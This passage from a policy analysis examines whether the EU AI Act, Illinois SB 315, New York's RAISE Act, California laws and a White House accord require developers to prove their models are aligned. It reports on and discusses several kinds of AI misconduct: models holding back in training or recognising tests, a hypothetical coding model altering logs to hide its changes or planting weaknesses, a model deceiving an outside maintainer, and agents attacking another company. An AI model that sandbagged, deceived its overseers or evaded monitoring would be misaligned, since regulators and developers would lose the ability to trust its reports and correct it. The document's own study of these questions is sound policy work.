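If researchers filled every gap in the debate sketch, it would meet the first of the five conditions for usable evidence, because it would make a claim about one system in one setting. It would also include an error rate, but that rate would come from a theorem whose assumptions held only approximately, and people could not check it by marking the agent's answers. Outsiders could reproduce the mathematics, as the correction to the stability theorem showed. But to confirm that the company had trained the agent as it claimed, they would need the company's training records and probably the model itself.

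The approach is most attractive because, unlike ordinary behavioural tests, it could provide evidence that holds even if the model behaves differently when tested. In the sketch, the company subjects the agent's real work to debate throughout its use, so the agent has no separate test to recognise. But a model that knows it is in training can still hold back, and the sketch offers no reliable solution to this problem, known as exploration hacking.

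In a safety case, the company must also state how many bad actions would lead to an unacceptable outcome and show that the agent will stay below that threshold. A regulator would still have to decide which outcomes are unacceptable.

Nobody could approve a system today based on the debate sketch. But a regulator could ask any developer that claims its model is aligned the questions the sketch leaves unanswered, starting with how the developer knows that the model did not hold back in training. If the developer had no answer, the regulator would know which part of the claim lacked support.

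## Whether any law or regulator requires the evidence

The European Commission is in a good position to ask such questions because, since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks. But neither the EU nor Illinois, New York or California requires a developer to prove that its model is aligned, or to get a regulator's approval before releasing it.

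### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to the most advanced ones, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

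The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the work on safety call the code a voluntary tool, so a provider can comply another way. Providers that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty.

The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signatories also accept that an assessment should consider the computing resources available when the model is in use. This is sensible because models given larger token budgets often score higher on capability tests.

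A signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The report covers the risks the provider identified, its analysis of them and what it did to reduce them. The provider of the coding model could include its 1,000 clean sabotage tests. However, providers set their own criteria for an acceptable risk, so the code sets no minimum number of clean tests.

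The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. But the Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself, and to tell a provider to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. UK AISI has neither power. The AI Office could therefore use a good method for verifying alignment as soon as one existed. Until then, how it judges these reports will determine how much alignment evidence providers need to produce.

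### State laws in the United States

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). From 1 January 2028, large developers must pay for one every year. The law, SB 315, also requires them to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report on it (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)).

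Auditors must be independent, and developers must give them all the material they need, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the audit report, which the developer must keep for the life of the model plus five years (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The public gets a summary and a redacted version. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier.

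Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate that their processes work. But a process can work as intended without showing whether the model is aligned. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the audit checks whether a developer complies with the law's requirements for frameworks. A developer that ran every sabotage test promised in its framework could therefore pass the audit, even if its model had recognised that each one was a test.

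The audits could still give outsiders a legal basis for seeing a company's records, which they have lacked. Any more demanding check of a model's alignment would need at least that much access.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks, and all developers of frontier models must publish reports on those models, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Large developers must also file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the statement as a record of the company's identity, contact details and ownership, so it provides no evidence about the model.

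New York's rules come closest to addressing alignment in their requirements on incidents. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception substantially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

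Suppose a developer uses the coding model on its own systems and finds it altering logs to hide its changes. The developer would have to report this if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The attack by Mythos 5 in July 2026 probably would not have counted as such an incident, because the model deceived an outside maintainer rather than Anthropic. The duty also applies only after a model has misbehaved, so a developer with nothing to report has not shown that its model is aligned.

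New York could ask developers for more evidence without passing another law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act. The office might, for example, specify what a developer's report on a model should include about tests for deception.

California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. In September 2026 it added two laws on outside assessment. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise and use credible methods, according to a press release from Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence (CIO Dive). Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor, so California may have qualified assessors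 before developers have any duty to use them. Illinois has already created that duty and given auditors until 2028 to prepare.

### Voluntary commitments in Washington

At the federal level, the Trump administration has relied on agreements with companies. An executive order of June 2026 set up a review of the national security risks of advanced models before their release. The review can last up to a month, and developers can decline to take part (Newsday, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework for these reviews. Researchers could not design their work to meet the framework's requirements while it remained confidential.

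On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment". An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will check that the controls work, and a board committee will oversee them.

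The accord explicitly mentions alignment but gives no method for measuring it. It establishes no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore test for different things and both claim to have kept their promise. The signatories plan to develop standards together and accept that turning the commitments into law may make sense.

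| Regime | What developers must do before release | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for signatories to the code | Send the AI Office a report on the model's risks | The AI Office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a report on the model | Independent auditors every year from 2028; the attorney general enforces the law |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a report on the model; large developers also file details of their ownership | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
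| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing, because assessment is voluntary | Verification organisations and registered auditors, if a developer hires them |
| White House accord | Nothing legally binding | The company's own team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |

### The British position

The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The business committee also asked for a separate regulator in its November report. The clause ministers proposed in October for the cyber security bill might give the government some power to inspect developers, but would not by itself create an AI regulator.

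The largest public fund devoted specifically to alignment is therefore in a country where no regulator has to use its results. A developer could still use a British-funded method in its report to the EU's AI Office, and an auditor in Illinois could study the same research. The fund's licence terms would also let it share some of the tools its grantees build. But British ministers would have no say over whether foreign regulators accepted the results, and those regulators might not need the evidence the fund had chosen to pay for.

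### Possible routes from research to rules

Most directly, a law, code or technical standard could name a method that UK AISI or one of its grantees had developed. A method could also become binding if a developer chose to include it in its own framework, because Illinois and New York require developers to follow the frameworks they write. If OpenAI promised in its framework to run UK AISI's supply-chain scenarios before every release, an auditor in Illinois would have to check that it did. It is unclear whether any code, standard or developer's framework yet uses the institute's methods in this way.

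OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address California's law and the EU's. The framework lists ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their use of AI, among the standards that influenced the company's approach. Following ISO 42001 may make a company more careful, but it would not show whether a particular model plants weaknesses in code.

The idea of a safety case has also spread. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. UK AISI published its own safety case templates and sketches, and in September 2026 OpenAI began using the term for its training runs. UK AISI may have helped to popularise the term. But OpenAI refers to the long-established use of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, so the shared term does not prove that publicly funded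 research changed the company's policy.

Technical standards may open a more formal route. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the international network of AI safety institutes, including Britain's, to help develop common standards for measuring capabilities, risks and safeguards. Each government would then decide whether to write them into law. OpenAI said it did not intend this as a system for licensing developers, requiring tests before release or approving models.

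### OpenAI's call for safety documentation

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It added that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that standard "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

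Under the more demanding guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set limits on this that would block further progress if exceeded (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). They should also store records of what AI agents do in a form that nobody can alter, and training runs should pause automatically if staff do not respond to a serious alert in time. These measures would give a regulator better evidence, particularly on whether models recognise tests. They would also partly answer the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases begin too late, when a model already exists. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once people use the model.

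OpenAI's guidelines leave the decision to the company. Several senior managers would review the documentation, and each could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, with its own advisory group and a board committee available to review decisions (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Several managers with vetoes are harder to persuade than one, but they all work for a company that loses money when training stops.

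OpenAI has other reasons to want a common requirement. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and later cited the competitive disadvantage as an argument for shared standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). If every developer had to meet the same standard, OpenAI could be cautious without falling behind its competitors. A rule modelled on its existing practice would also cost it less to follow than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. OpenAI also needed to show governments that it was taking safety seriously after its agents attacked another company that summer.

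The proposal isn't wrong just because OpenAI has an interest in it. OpenAI made a real sacrifice by pausing, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. That interest matters most in deciding who should write the requirement and judge whether a developer has met it. A government could accept OpenAI's argument for safety documentation and still give an independent regulator the veto.

Anthropic has been more willing to give government a role. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments before training, independent tests and government power to block unsafe models (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Anthropic had already shared a narrower draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that bill would let the Commerce Department stop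 a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model was likely to cause a disaster soon. The disaster would have to cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, and it would have to result from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

This is a clear threshold for harm, but test results are hard to compare with it. If testers found that the coding model plants weaknesses in 3 out of 1,000 tasks, whether those weaknesses could injure 50 people would depend on who finds them and whether the model maintains a billing system or a hospital system. A judge might therefore allow the model's release even though the tests had clearly disproved its developer's claim that it was aligned. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it could remove some of the demand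 for evidence that Illinois and New York have created.

### Whether research or a mandate should come first

The argument for doing the research first is that nobody can write a standard for evidence that does not exist. The debate sketch requires a developer to show that its model did not hold back in training, but the evidence for this is missing. If a law required that evidence now, no developer could honestly supply it. The regulator would have to stop every advanced model or accept weaker evidence, and accepting a weak test would give official approval to any model that had learned to pass it.

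In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies stop at agreed capability limits until their ability to monitor models had reached a "concrete milestone", but he did not say what the first limit should be (do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that he admitted the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the perplexity values that OpenAI has published. Even verified values would measure only capability, so a regulator could use them to decide when to ask for evidence of alignment, but not as that evidence.

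Supporters of a mandate answer that researchers and companies produce the evidence that somebody pays for or requires. Push funding gives a grantee no reason to build the particular test a regulator needs, and none of the ten Alignment Project awards with public descriptions is mainly about verification. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, doubts that companies will address the risks unless governments change their incentives to test models and fix problems (Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026)). Other industries have had to provide safety evidence before regulators settled on a method for producing it. Offshore oil operators, for example, must make their own safety case for each installation, though engineers understand burst pipes much better than anyone understands deception in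 AI models.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of evidence. Governments can already require capability evaluations, incident reports and access for outside testers, and can refuse a model that fails a behavioural test. They don't need a theory of alignment to do any of this. The case for doing research first is much stronger when the law would require positive proof that a model is aligned.

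A mandate can also encourage the wrong research. The Illinois audits will probably create demand for people who can check whether a developer followed its framework. They will do little to support research on detecting models that hold back in training, unless a developer has promised to check for that. A legislature that wants evidence of alignment therefore has to name the claim developers must support, even if it leaves the method open.

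One way to do this would be to make missing evidence count against the developer. Amodei's outline includes such a rule, which would require companies to meet safety thresholds before developing more advanced models. Another such rule could bar the use of any model capable of attacking well-defended networks on critical software until its developer had shown, to a stated level of confidence, that the model would not sabotage that software. A developer without the evidence could still sell the model for other uses, and would have a commercial reason to fund the missing research.

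Nobody knows how long the research will take, and if no developer could ever produce the evidence, a temporary restriction would become a permanent ban on those uses. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill for a broader ban, which would outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers stopping development neither feasible nor desirable. A legislature that adopted a temporary restriction would have to decide in advance which uses it would give up if the research failed.
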